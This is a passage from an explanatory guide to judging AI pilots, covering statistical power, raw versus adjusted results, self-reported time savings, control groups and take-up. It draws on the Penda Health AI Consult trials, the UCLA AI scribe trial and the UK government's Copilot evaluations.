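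The council's pilot was too small to show whether AI saved time. Its 90% interval runs from 1.3 minutes lost to 5.3 minutes saved. With a large sample, an interval around zero can be narrow, as in Humlum and Vestergaard's Danish estimates, which excluded effects on pay larger than 2%.

Equivalence tests need large samples too. If the assistant has no effect, each group needs about 17 × variance ÷ (margin squared) people, which is 107 for the council. So a pilot too small to detect a saving of 4 minutes is also too small to rule one out. If the assistant really saves 2 minutes, ruling out a saving of 4 minutes takes about 310 people in each group, because the true effect is closer to the margin.

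A buyer may need only half of the test. The council would cancel the licence for any saving under 4 minutes, so it only has to show that the saving is below 4 minutes and can leave out the test for a loss. Whether they use the full test or half of it, managers should fix the margin before they see the data, because afterwards they could make almost any null result look conclusive by choosing a wide enough margin.

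Some analysts instead calculate power after the pilot, using the measured difference as if it were the true effect. For the council's 2-minute difference, this gives 17%. The figure only restates the p-value, so any non-significant result will appear to have had low power. The interval is more useful because it shows which effects are still possible.

### AI Consult in Kenya: the first study

Two studies of one tool, in the same clinic chain and year, show how much the choice of outcome affects power. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, see most of its patients. In January 2025 Penda introduced the second version of AI Consult, which runs inside the electronic medical record. OpenAI's GPT-4o checks the notes in the background as the clinician writes them and returns a green, yellow or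 red signal. The clinician has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda had randomly given half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics access to AI Consult. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had access, rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. From March onwards, when Penda was coaching clinicians to use the tool, those with access made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

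OpenAI funded the study, and OpenAI and Penda staff worked on it. The error results come from a rated sample much smaller than the headline 39,849 visits, and the rated visits came from only 106 clinicians, which limits precision. After adjusting for clustering by clinician and for differences between clinics, Korom and colleagues still estimated statistically significant falls of 17% in diagnostic errors and 12% in treatment errors.

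When Penda called patients eight days later, 3.8% of those whose clinicians had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

Errors were easy to study because they were common. The published figures imply that physicians found diagnostic errors in about 35% of the visits without AI and treatment errors in more than half. The rule of thumb still works for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of p, using a variance of p(1 − p). Before allowing for clustering, detecting a 16% relative fall takes about 1,150 visits in each group if the starting rate is 35%, and about 28,000 if it is 2%.

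### The randomised trial of patient outcomes

The second study did use an outcome with a rate of about 2%. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, by then running on the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between 22 April and 16 July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency or higher-level care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis or death. Physicians who did not know the patient's group judged each case.

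Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. They assumed a design effect of 1.5, with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies a ρ of only about 0.006. The rule of thumb gives roughly 2,400 patients per group. Multiplying by 1.5 for clustering and allowing for the loss of 10% of patients brings the total for both groups to about 7,900, and the team aimed for 9,000.

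A halving was an ambitious target because a clinician has to read the advice, act on it and change a patient's course within two weeks. Many patients in primary care also recover whatever the clinician does. Co-author Alastair Denniston said in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning might produce only small changes in outcomes.

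Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77, with an interval from 0.55 to 1.08 and a p-value of 0.13. The odds of an event are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it doesn't, so a ratio of 0.77 means 23% lower odds of failure with AI. An expert panel reviewed 2,000 of the visits and gave clinicians with AI better ratings for their notes, diagnoses and treatment plans. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis, for example, were 74% higher.

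#### Why the raw and adjusted figures disagree

The raw percentages make AI look slightly worse, while the adjusted odds ratio makes it look better. Both can be correct calculations from the same data. Imagine two clinics, one of which sees sicker patients, where the AI tool cuts failures by a fifth in both:

| | Failures without AI | Failures with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
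| Clinic B | 30 of 1,000 (3.0%) | 72 of 3,000 (2.4%) |
| Both clinics | 60 of 4,000 (1.5%) | 80 of 4,000 (2.0%) |

AI did better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients were at the clinic with more failures. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

The Kenyan groups were unevenly spread in this way. The Pipeline clinic had 585 patients in the control group and 90 in the AI group, Zimmerman had 401 and 1,088, and Kawangware had 24 and 329. Such gaps can easily arise by chance when a trial randomises clinicians and has only about six per clinic. Agweyu and colleagues used a model that gives each clinic and each clinician a separate baseline, so it mostly compares clinicians who work in similar conditions. They do not discuss the reversal, but the uneven spread is the most likely explanation. A few busy clinicians with unusually high failure rates could have contributed,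 because they carry more weight in the raw totals than in the model.

The adjusted figure is the better estimate, but it is fragile because there were only 196 failures among 103 clinicians. That is fewer than two each on average, which is very little information for estimating individual baselines. Agweyu and colleagues also report that estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured AI, but this is weaker support than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

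The news coverage could leave readers with opposite impressions. The University of Birmingham reported treatment failure as 2.2% against 2.0%. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR story, reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant. Readers of a pilot report should check whether it gives raw or adjusted results and, if the two differ in direction, ask how the groups were spread across sites.

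#### What the trial can rule out

Agweyu and colleagues write in their abstract that AI assistance "did not reduce treatment failure". Taken alone, that is the wording Altman and Bland objected to, since the interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure to 8% higher. In the discussion section, Agweyu and colleagues are more careful and describe the result as "bounded inference", meaning that the data make large benefits unlikely but can't rule out smaller ones. They estimate 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more.

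The trial was planned to detect a halving of the failure rate, and whether its results exclude that effect depends on the scale. Halving a 2% failure rate corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.5, just outside the main interval. In absolute terms, it means 10 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, which is inside the range of 13 fewer to 1 more. The trial therefore makes a halving look improbable but doesn't quite exclude it.

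Like the office licence that costs 0.5% of salary, AI Consult costs so little that it might pay for itself even if its effect is far smaller than the trial could detect. The model cost about 4 cents a patient, or $40 for every 1,000. If the tool prevents 5 failures among those patients, avoiding each one costs $8, or $40 if it prevents only 1. These figures leave out the cost of building and running the tool and training staff. The group with AI also spent 15 cents less per patient on antibiotics (interval 4 to 25 cents), a saving larger than the cost of the model.

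#### Why a larger trial would need about 139,000 patients

Bilal Mateen, a senior author on the trial and chief AI officer at PATH, the nonprofit that sponsored it, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The paper says it would take more than 100,000 to detect modest differences in rare clinical events. The team decided not to extend the trial.

The number of patients needed depends heavily on the outcome. To detect the 23% fall in the odds of treatment failure that the trial estimated, a new trial would need about 41,000 patients, assuming the same design effect. Hospitalisation and death were much rarer, affecting 17 patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group, or about 0.3% overall. Detecting a 25% fall from the control group's rate would take about 122,000 patients even without clustering, so Mateen's figure is about what one would expect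 for serious events. The trial was also too small to provide much evidence about rare harms.

The extra patients would also have to be seen by extra clinicians. If the same 103 clinicians saw all 139,000 patients, each would see about 1,350, and at the planned ρ the design effect would rise from 1.5 to about 8.6. Fifteen times as many patients would then provide less than three times as much information on treatment failure. Penda has just over 100 clinical officers, so a larger trial would have to include other health systems, where AI Consult might have a different effect.

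### Comparing a significant result with a non-significant one

Organisations often try two products and find a significant benefit from only one of them. This does not show that the products differ, because neither p-value measures the difference between them.

A trial at UCLA Health, a university health system in Los Angeles, shows how the comparison can mislead. It tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomly assigned 238 physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, to Nabla or to usual care, from November 2024 to January 2025. According to the trial's registration, reproduced on the website Syfrah (2025), UCLA ran it to help choose a scribe for the whole system. The main outcome was the change in the time physicians spent writing each note, from their average over the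 six months before the trial to its second month.

Physicians given access to Nabla cut their note time by 9.5% relative to the control group (interval 1.8% to 17.2%, p = 0.02). Those given access to DAX cut theirs by 1.7% (interval from a 9.4% reduction to a 5.9% increase, p = 0.66). Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of visits and Nabla in 29.5%, so these are average effects on everyone who got access, including on the many notes they wrote without the tools.

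The time saved per note is small. In UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds for Nabla users, and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds for the control group, which had no scribe. A hospital without a control group would have credited Nabla with all 41 seconds, although 18 of them would probably have been saved anyway.

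The separate p-values for Nabla (0.02) and DAX (0.66) make the difference between the two products look much more certain than it is. The trial's preprint, *A Randomized-Clinical Trial of Two Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (2025), compares them directly. Nabla users spent 7.8% less time on each note than DAX users, with an interval from 0.1% to 15.5% and a p-value of 0.05. This borderline result leans towards Nabla, but the true difference could be almost nothing.

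The intervals also show that the trial established little about DAX. Each interval extends about 7.7 percentage points on either side of the estimate, so the trial had 80% power only for differences of about 11% or more. The interval for DAX includes a saving of 9%, nearly as large as Nabla's estimated effect.

Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant*, pointed out that a change in statistical significance is often not itself statistically significant. Gelman (2019) gave an example in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052*. Most researchers would ignore a p-value of 0.2 and regard 0.005 as very strong evidence, yet these correspond to estimates 1.28 and 2.81 standard errors from zero, which differ by only 1.53. If the estimates came from two identical, independent experiments, their difference would have a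 standard error √2 times as large as either one's. The gap would then be about 1.1 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.28.

UCLA's direct comparison was more precise than that because both products shared one control group, which cancels out when they are compared with each other. If two hospitals had each tested one scribe against their own control group and obtained the same estimates and intervals, the p-value for the difference would have been about 0.16. Buyers make this weaker comparison when they set one supplier's successful trial beside a competitor's disappointing one. It is also uncertain whether scribes save time in general. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (2026), a review that pools earlier studies, rates the evidence on documentation time as low-certainty, with an interval that includes zero.

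The same mistake can occur within one study. In Kenya, Korom and colleagues found that AI Consult cut treatment errors by 4.3% in the first month (interval −3.0% to 11.1%) and by 12.7% (6.8% to 18.3%) after Penda began coaching clinicians. They took the larger effect as evidence that the coaching was valuable. Only the second result is significant, but a direct comparison of the two periods, treating them as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.07. For diagnostic errors, which fell by 6.4% and then by 16.0%, the p-value is about 0.18. Coaching may well have helped, since clinicians with the tool left far fewer red alerts unresolved once it began. But Penda coached all these clinicians at the same time, so they might also have improved through practice, and the error rates alone can't show how much the coaching contributed.

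## What the pilot measured and what it was compared with

A pilot with enough people can still fail to answer its main question if its organisers record the wrong outcome or can't tell how the work would have gone without the AI system. British government trials of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook, Teams and other Microsoft programs, had both problems. In autumn 2024, twelve public bodies gave Copilot to 20,000 staff in a three-month trial run by the Government Digital Service (GDS). GDS (2025) reported in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* that users saved 26 minutes a day.

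Two of the departments that took part also published their own evaluations. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) put the saving at 19 minutes a day in *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). The Department for Business and Trade (DBT) wrote in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) that it "did not find evidence" that time savings had improved productivity. All three results rest mainly on what staff said about their own time, and nobody measured how much work the staff completed, so the results contradict each other less than they seem to.

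### From using a tool to saving money

An AI tool benefits an organisation through several steps: staff use the tool, a task takes less time, people finish more work or finish it sooner, the work is at least as good as before, and the organisation then spends less or provides a better service. An effect can disappear between any two of these steps.

Suppose each of the council's caseworkers writes six letters a day, and the drafting assistant saves 4 minutes on each, or 24 minutes a day. If only six letters arrive per caseworker each day, caseworkers will spend that time on other tasks. If they send more letters but more of them contain mistakes, people write back and the queue grows again. Even if the extra letters are good, the council saves money only if it cuts overtime, leaves a vacancy open or clears a backlog that it would have paid an agency to handle.

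The result therefore depends on which link the evaluators measure. Frontier Economics gives a hypothetical trial in which civil servants spend 3 hours 15 minutes on each briefing note with an AI tool and 4 hours 55 minutes without it. The notes score about the same for quality, and both groups complete about five notes, presumably because ministers ask for the same number either way. Evaluators who counted only the notes would report a null result, even though time per note fell by a third.

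*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 7,137 workers at 66 large firms to get Copilot or carry on as before, between September 2023 and October 2024. Three of the four main researchers worked for Microsoft. They used logs from Microsoft's programs rather than workers' memories. Workers who were offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, from an average of 11.7, or about 15 minutes less a day. They replied to about as many email threads as the control group and spent about as long in meetings. Among regular Word users, the number of documents completed rose by about 4%, with an interval from a 2% fall to a 10% rise. The email saving is well established, but the researchers could not see the content of anyone's work, so they could not tell what the firms gained from it.

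Organisations often convert saved minutes into money without knowing how staff used the time. GDS calculated that saving 26 minutes a day would add up to 13 working days a year, which would be worth about £2,300 per person at a salary of £40,000. But GDS wrote that it could not identify how staff had spent the time they saved, so nobody knows how much of that value the government received.

Some benefits can't be measured as time saved. A DBT user with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) said Copilot had "levelled the playing field", and a user with a hearing disability could relax in meetings because the details were easy to recall afterwards. An improvement at one step may also not lead to improvements at later ones. In Kenya, AI Consult improved clinicians' notes without clearly improving patients' outcomes.

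### Where the 26 and the 19 minutes came from

GDS surveyed users towards the end of its trial and received 7,115 responses. Respondents chose a band for the time Copilot saved them each day, from under 5 minutes to more than an hour. GDS averaged the midpoints of the bands, counting the top one as 60 minutes, and got 26 minutes a day. That figure is based on users' own estimates, and the trial had no comparison group.

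The respondents were probably keener on Copilot than most staff. Only 2% said they had not used it at all, whereas the software's logs showed that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't respond had saved no time, the average saving across all 20,000 staff would be about 9 minutes. Had all staff responded, the average reported saving would probably have been between 9 and 26 minutes.

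DWP did have a comparison group. In February 2025 it surveyed all 3,549 staff with a Copilot licence, of whom 1,716 replied. In March it surveyed a sample of 9,300 staff without one, chosen to match the users' grades and business areas, and 2,535 replied. Staff chose a time band to show how long they spent each day on each of eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. DWP took the lowest value in each band, averaged across the eight tasks, and compared users with non-users. It had no figures from before the trial.

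The 19 minutes is an average saving per task, but DWP's summary presents it as a daily saving, and Markson (2026), in *Copilot trial*, reported it that way without explaining the comparison. DWP estimated the saving for each task separately, from 9 minutes for transcribing or summarising meetings to 26 for searching for information, and 19 is the average of those estimates. They add up to 155 minutes, or about a third of a working day, which is hard to believe. When DWP asked users directly how much time Copilot saved them each day, their answers averaged about 37 minutes by GDS's midpoint method, or 28 if each answer counts as the lowest value in its band.

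The estimate also depended heavily on the adjustment for interest in AI. Users appeared to save 10 minutes per task (interval 7 to 12) before any adjustment, 12 after adjusting for grade, age and job, and 19 (17 to 22) after also adjusting for interest in AI. DWP had committed to the fullest adjustment in advance, so it did not pick the largest figure afterwards. It reasons that people who are keen on AI spend longer on these tasks when they don't have Copilot, which would hide part of the saving. That is possible, but DWP asked users how interested they had been after they had used Copilot for months, and acknowledges that this may have affected their answers. If people who liked Copilot remembered being keener than they were, the adjustment could distort the estimate in either direction.

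### What DBT measured

DBT had 1,000 Copilot licences for October to December 2024. It gave about 70% to volunteers and about 30% to a random sample of staff. In November it asked licence holders to keep a diary for a week, recording each task they did with Copilot, how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. DBT received 300 usable diaries, a response rate of 32%.

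DBT took the difference between the two times as the initial saving, then corrected it. If someone had not used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot, DBT replaced the saving with a loss equal to the time spent. Suppose someone makes four images in 30 minutes each and thinks each would have taken 90 minutes by hand. The initial saving is 60 minutes an image. If they throw one away, three savings of 60 minutes and one loss of 30 average out to a saving of 37.5 minutes an image. If one of the images they kept was also for a slide that wouldn't otherwise have had a picture, the average falls to 15 minutes.

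The corrections turned an average saving of 1.5 hours on generating images into a loss of half an hour, and cut the saving on data analysis from 2 hours to 0.6. The saving on drafting documents fell only from 1.5 hours to 1.3. Subtracting unused output is sensible, since staff presumably had to do the work again or go without it. Subtracting new tasks is harsher, because it treats all new work as worthless, and a summary of a meeting that nobody would otherwise have written up may be useful. DBT also credited Copilot with the full saving whenever someone used its output, even if the result was worse than what they would have produced alone.

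DBT did not publish a daily total. Multiplying the corrected saving for each kind of task by the number of times respondents recorded it gives a rough estimate of about 2 hours a week for each diary, or 25 minutes a day, which is almost the same as GDS's figure. DBT warned that its findings were not comparable with other departments', and the similarity may be partly luck, but the diaries give no reason to think that Copilot saved less time at DBT.

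To check the diaries, DBT watched 11 people do short tasks, six with Copilot and five without. Each person did two of the four tasks, so every comparison involved three people with Copilot and two or three without.

| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Quality out of 5, with and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 and 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1 and 2 |
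| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.7 and 3.5 |

With so few people, one slow reader could account for much of the gap in summarising. DBT said to treat the results with caution, but it also concluded that they showed similar trends to the diaries, which suggested that bias had little effect. This conclusion is too generous, because the two sets of results differ on data analysis and presentations. Copilot saved time on data analysis in the diaries, but the work took longer with it in the observed sessions. It saved no time on presentations in the diaries, but saved nearly 8 minutes in the sessions while producing worse slides.

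### What DBT's sentence can and cannot mean

DBT described its design as partly an evaluation "without a counterfactual", meaning it had no measure of what would have happened without Copilot. Productivity was one of the evaluation's three themes, but the questions under that heading were about time savings and extra tasks. *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* (Thomas and Woolgar, 2025) lists the trial's aims as learning about use, time savings, satisfaction and accuracy. DBT states in its evaluation that finding out whether time savings led to productivity gains "was not a key aim", and that it therefore collected limited data.

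The evidence from outside the pilot came from six colleagues without Copilot, five in a focus group and one by email. They had not noticed colleagues with Copilot becoming more productive. Few people would notice a colleague gaining 25 minutes a day, so their answers are weak evidence of whether Copilot helped.

DBT's sentence means that DBT had almost no data on output, not that output stayed the same or that any gain was too small to matter. This isn't a null result, because DBT never measured a difference in output that it could compare with zero. The evaluation doesn't show that Copilot raises productivity either, because the 25 minutes of reported time savings is only an early step between using Copilot and producing more.

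Some of the press reported the lack of evidence as a finding of no improvement. Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) claimed in its headline that the trial had found "no productivity improvement", although the article quoted DBT's wording accurately. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* was more careful. Ticong's *Microsoft Copilot Study* (2025) reported that satisfaction had risen "while productivity did not", though DBT had measured neither before the pilot.

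Ticong also wrote that extra work on tasks such as scheduling and generating images often offset the savings. Those two tasks made up only 36 of the 1,411 uses in DBT's calculation. Users estimated that they spent about 19 extra hours on them in total and saved more than 600 hours on everything else.

### Why users' own estimates can mislead

Users who fill in a diary or survey have to compare their work with how it would have gone without AI. In METR's early-2025 trial, experienced developers believed that AI tools had made them faster when the tools had slowed them down. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports a related error on simple tasks. Participants expected AI to save 55.7 seconds, but it saved 7.5. They estimated the time without AI about correctly, but they thought the task would take 43 seconds with AI and it took 86.

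DBT's respondents estimated how long a task took with Copilot after they had finished it, so their error may have been smaller, provided that they counted the time they spent on prompts and checking. A survey that asks only for the time saved, as GDS's did, gives people less help in making an estimate. People who had already used AI in the experiment were also more likely to believe that it made them faster, which is a problem for any evaluation that questions only users.

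Respondents may also have a stake in the answer. DWP surveyed users in February 2025, when their licences were due to end in March, and 77% said they were extremely interested in keeping them. DWP acknowledges that this may have affected the time savings they reported.

Averages can also misrepresent the typical user. In the survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), people who had used generative AI in the previous week spent 3.8% less time working on average, but about half reported almost no change. A minority who reported savings of more than 20% accounted for much of the average.

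#### Volunteers

People who volunteer for a pilot tend to be keener on the technology than their colleagues, and may have more work that suits it. In its Copilot trial, DWP gave out licences first come, first served, often on the recommendation of a manager or colleague. Users and non-users differed far more in their interest in Copilot before the trial than in grade, age or job role. Results from volunteers are a fair guide if the organisation will only give licences to people who ask, but they probably overstate the benefit of giving one to everybody.

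DBT's random licences were meant to reduce this problem, but keeping a diary was effectively voluntary too. About 35% of the volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about 18% of the randomly chosen staff, and volunteers wrote 82% of the diaries. DBT decided not to adjust for this because satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two groups. But with only about 54 diaries from randomly chosen staff, the test could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.4 standard deviations or more, and a smaller difference would still have inflated the results.

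#### Spillover between users and non-users

Even with a good control group, a pilot's result can be misleading if the tool affects people who don't have it. This is called spillover, and it can make the measured difference too small or too large. If caseworkers with the assistant share their best drafts with colleagues in the control group, the pilot understates the saving, just as it does when the control group uses its own chatbots. The pilot can also overstate the benefit if, for example, the assistant saves caseworkers 4 minutes a letter but writes longer letters, which take managers an extra 3 minutes each to approve. A pilot that timed only caseworkers would show a saving of 4 minutes a letter, but the council would save only 1.

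One DWP user said that Copilot had also saved colleagues time, because they no longer had to answer questions. In the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, some workers in the control group got Copilot licences anyway.

Dillon and colleagues also checked whether Copilot changed work more for people whose close coworkers also had it, and found no significant difference. But even in the half of the sample with more Copilot users around them, only 37% of close coworkers had access on average, so the experiment could not show what happens when a whole team has it.

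### A test the departments could have afforded

DBT drew about 300 licence holders at random from its UK staff, within each directorate group and grade. Colleagues in the same groups and grades who were not drawn could have served as a control group. To run an experiment, DBT also needed only a measure of work that existed for both the licence holders and the control group. Volunteers had already taken their licences, so the result would have applied to staff who had not volunteered.

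In a planned version, the department would first choose staff whose work can be counted, such as people who answer letters, process claims or handle personnel cases. Before anyone received a licence, managers would agree on one main measure and the smallest gain that would justify the price. The measure might be cases closed per week, or days from request to sign-off if the number of requests is fixed. Case systems often already record both, including for the months before the pilot.

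Quality needs a separate check. An expert who doesn't know who had Copilot could score a random sample of finished work, and DBT's analysts marked the observed tasks in this way. A department can also fix its analysis in advance, as DWP did when it chose eleven main tests before collecting data and adjusted for the risk that one would look significant by chance.

A lottery would then assign half the people to receive Copilot in October and the other half in January, which is known as staggered access. Comparing the two groups from October to December would show the effect of being offered Copilot. The second group's output should also start to rise in January, which provides a check on the first result. Staggering also answers the common objection that a control group is unfair, because everyone gets a licence within three months. GDS had an accidental version of this, since some departments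 did not finish distributing licences until the end of the first month. If the late licences had gone to people chosen at random, the delay would have provided a month's control group at no cost.

A pilot that measured output would have needed a manageable number of people. If the 25 minutes a day saved in DBT's diaries had all turned into extra work, output would have risen by about 5.6%. If output varied as much as it does in the claims office, and earlier records explained as much of the variation, a pilot would need about 170 people in each group to have 80% power to detect that rise. But only 64% of DBT's licence holders used Copilot in an average week. If the others gained nothing, the average effect on everyone offered a licence would be about 3.6%, and the pilot would need about 400 people in each group. DBT may not have had 800 staff whose work could be counted, but the twelve bodies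 in the GDS trial, which included the tax authority and DWP, almost certainly did between them.

Firms have already run trials of this kind with the same product. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion paper to the experiment by Dillon and colleagues, reports that most firms kept to the random assignment for the full six months and that the researchers used data Microsoft was already collecting. It adds that most firms kept their highest-priority workers out of the study because every participant had only a 50% chance of a licence. Staggered access should weaken the incentive to do this, since nobody has to go without for long.

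The extra work is mostly planning and record-keeping. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) proposes a checklist for anyone who claims that AI saves time, and describes most of it as bookkeeping. The government's own guidance on evaluating AI came too late for the departments to plan around. *Evaluation Task Force flags new guidance on AI tools* (Dunton, 2025) reported its publication on 28 January 2025, four weeks after DBT's licences had ended.

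A pilot can't withhold a tool from a control group once everyone has it. DWP, for example, gave all its staff the free version of Copilot in April 2025. For that situation, Frontier Economics suggests randomising encouragement, so that some staff get training and reminders and others don't. Comparing the two groups shows what the encouragement adds. It can also show how the tool affects people who use it because of the encouragement, as long as the encouragement affects their work only by getting them to use the tool.

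## Undisclosed operating conditions and low use

Even if the council's pilot had enough caseworkers, a fair control group and a good measure of output, its result would apply only to the drafting assistant as it ran during those eight weeks. If the supplier's engineers had corrected drafts every evening, the saving would shrink once they left. If only eight of the 50 caseworkers had ever opened the assistant, a null result would be weak evidence about the quality of its drafts. Readers can allow for the corrections or the low use only if the council reports them.

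### The conditions a reader needs

Operating conditions are everything that shaped how the system ran. The table lists the main ones and how each, if undisclosed, tends to make the system look compared with how it would look in wide use.

| Condition | What the report should give | How the system looks if the report leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Model and release date | Exact version, and any change during the pilot | Worse, if a newer model has replaced it. Better, if customers later get a cheaper one |
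| Settings | For example, how long the model may reason before it answers | Better, if the pilot used slower and costlier settings than customers get |
| Instructions | The standing text that tells the model how to behave, and who wrote it | Better, if specialists tuned it on the pilot's own cases. Worse, if nobody adapted it to the work |
| Data and tool access | Which records and programs the system could use | Better, if staff tidied the records first. Worse, if it lacked records it would normally have |
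| Safeguards | Filters, blocked actions and approval steps | Better, if the organisers relaxed them for the pilot |
| Usage limits | Caps on requests, length or hours of access | Better, if only the full service has caps. Worse, if only the pilot had them |
| Training | Hours per user, and who taught them | Better, because later users usually get less |
| Vendor support | Supplier staff on call, and how quickly they fixed faults | Better, because the supplier can't give thousands of users the same attention |
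| Human review | Who checked the output, and how much they changed | Better, if wide use will have fewer checks |
| Hidden human work | Any task that people did in the system's place | Better, sometimes by the whole of the apparent performance |

Most of these undisclosed conditions make the system look better, because a pilot team can support 50 people far more closely than 5,000. After a failure, the system's supporters usually mention the conditions that made it look worse, such as an old model or missing records.

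Changing only a model's instructions can change a pilot's result. In the 2023–24 school year, University of Pennsylvania researchers tested two GPT-4 tutors with nearly a thousand Turkish high school students. According to Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor. They Did Worse*, one tutor behaved like ordinary ChatGPT and would give away answers, while the researchers told the other to help students find answers themselves. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the first tutor solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI but scored 17% worse on a later test. Students with the second tutor solved 127% more practice problems and did no worse on the test. If a report mentioned only that the tutor used GPT-4, a school could not predict which result it would get.

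Limits on access can also affect a pilot's results. *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning* describes an experiment in which students who could consult an AI tutor at any time outperformed those with restricted access by 0.21 standard deviations. Students in the restricted group sent bursts of questions as soon as the tutor became available, which seemed to interrupt their learning. A pilot with a tight cap on use could therefore underestimate the benefit of a product that has no cap.

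### Hidden human work

In April 2025 the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged Albert Saniger, founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with securities fraud and wire fraud. Nate offered to complete a purchase on any shopping site with one tap. Prosecutors allege that Saniger told investors AI did this without human intervention except in unusual cases, when in fact hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines entered the orders by hand. Prosecutors put the actual automation rate at effectively zero.

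These are allegations about what Saniger told investors, and Nate was not running a pilot for a buyer. But a retailer that had piloted the app by checking whether orders arrived would probably have recorded a success. Problems would have come later, because a call centre needs more staff as orders increase, whereas software costs little more to run. The retailer's customers also might not have expected strangers to handle their details.

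Human help in a pilot is not a flaw if the organisers disclose it. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 students at five British secondary schools, in which Google's LearnLM model drafted chat messages about maths. Expert tutors supervised the model and could revise each message. *Research Notes*, from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, adds that the tutors approved 76.4% of the messages with little or no editing.

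The tutors changed or replaced nearly a quarter of the model's drafts. Some of those drafts may only have been clumsy, but a school that used the model without supervisors would send them all to students. Keeping the supervisors would mean paying them for about 556 hours of checking per 100,000 messages, at 20 seconds a message. Because the trial's organisers disclosed the review, a school can work out both consequences before it buys.

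### When few people use the system

Take-up is the share of people offered a system who use it. Suppose the council offers its assistant to 50 caseworkers, and 20 of them use it and save 5 minutes a letter. The other 30 save nothing, so the average saving across all 50 is 2 minutes a letter. That average is the effect of offering the assistant, and statisticians call its estimate the intention-to-treat effect.

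The effect on users is 5 minutes, but the council can't observe it directly, because it doesn't know which people in the control group would have used the assistant. It can calculate it:

effect on users = effect of the offer ÷ take-up

Here the estimated effect on people who use the system is 2 ÷ 0.4, or 5 minutes. If some of the control group also use the system, the analyst divides by the difference in take-up between the groups instead. The formula assumes that the offer has no effect on people who don't use the system.

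A manager deciding whether to hand out more licences in the same way needs to know the effect of offering a licence. The effect on users helps in deciding whether the assistant is worth promoting, but it covers only people who chose to use it. Colleagues who had to be pushed to use it might gain less.

Comparing users with non-users is simpler but much less reliable, since people who take up a tool differ from those who don't. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes a study of Goblins, a maths website with an AI tutor, among 6,000 middle school students in Arizona during the 2025–26 school year. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on the year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all, but they may simply have been keener on maths.

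The share of students counted as users also depends on how use is defined. Half the Goblins students reached two problems a week, but only 6% used the site for at least half an hour a week. Barshay notes that education researchers speak of a "five-percent problem", because only about one student in 20 typically uses learning software as its makers recommend. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues found in *Access is Not Enough* that nearly half of the primary school pupils told to use an AI reading platform on their own never did, although their schools had set aside time for it. When a human tutor encouraged the pupils, use rose by only one to four minutes a week, according to Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem*.

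Low take-up makes an effect much harder to detect. If 15% of the people offered a system use it, the average effect of the offer is 15% of the effect on users. The number of people a pilot needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so the pilot needs about 44 times as many (1 ÷ 0.15²) as one in which everyone uses the system. A null result from this pilot is good evidence that the offer achieved little, but very poor evidence about how the system affects the people who use it.

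### The University of Maryland trial

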